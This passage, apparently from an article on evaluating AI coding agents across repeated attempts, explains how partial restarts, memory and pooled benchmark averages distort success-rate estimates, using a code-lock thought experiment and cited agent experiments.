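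The effect of a partial restart also depends on what it keeps. When Luna had produced three invalid commands in a row, Jain and Vedam cleared the conversation but kept the edited files. This stopped the invalid commands from ending the run. But none of the 20 runs with this treatment solved the issue, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. One possible reason is that the files still contained wrong edits. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in a conversation can lead a model to make more, but clearing the conversation doesn't remove errors the agent has already written into its code.

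### Extrapolating from fresh attempts

The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the wrong chance of success for an agent whose memory changes its chances. For the ten-code lock, it predicts 65% after ten guesses instead of 100%. It can also greatly overestimate success. An agent that has a 10% chance of starting with the right idea, and otherwise keeps returning to the same wrong one, still has only a 10% chance of success after ten attempts.

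An evaluator who sees only the first few stateful attempts may not notice the error. After two guesses at the lock, the success rate is 20% with memory and 19% without, and the evaluator would need thousands of locks to tell them apart reliably. An early lead can also be misleading, as it would have been in Qin and colleagues' experiment if they had stopped each task after a quarter of the time.

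Averages over a benchmark can hide learning. Suppose 1,000 locks each have two possible codes, another 1,000 each have a hundred, and the guesser never repeats a wrong code. The first guess opens 510 of the 2,000 locks and the second opens 510 of the remaining 1,490, but the third opens only 10 of the remaining 980. The pooled completion hazard rises from 26% to 34% and then drops to 1%, even though the hazard for each lock rises with every guess until the lock opens. An evaluator who fitted a Weibull or power-law curve to the pooled results could easily conclude that the guesser was getting worse.

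To measure learning, an evaluator has to run the agent with and without its memory on the same tasks and give both versions the same total budget. Wang and colleagues compare one long session with the best of three short ones to measure the value of sustained work within a task, and compare long sessions with and without a library to measure the value of experience from earlier tasks. Both comparisons need repeating, because two series with the same model and set-up differed by as much as 20.9 percentage points.
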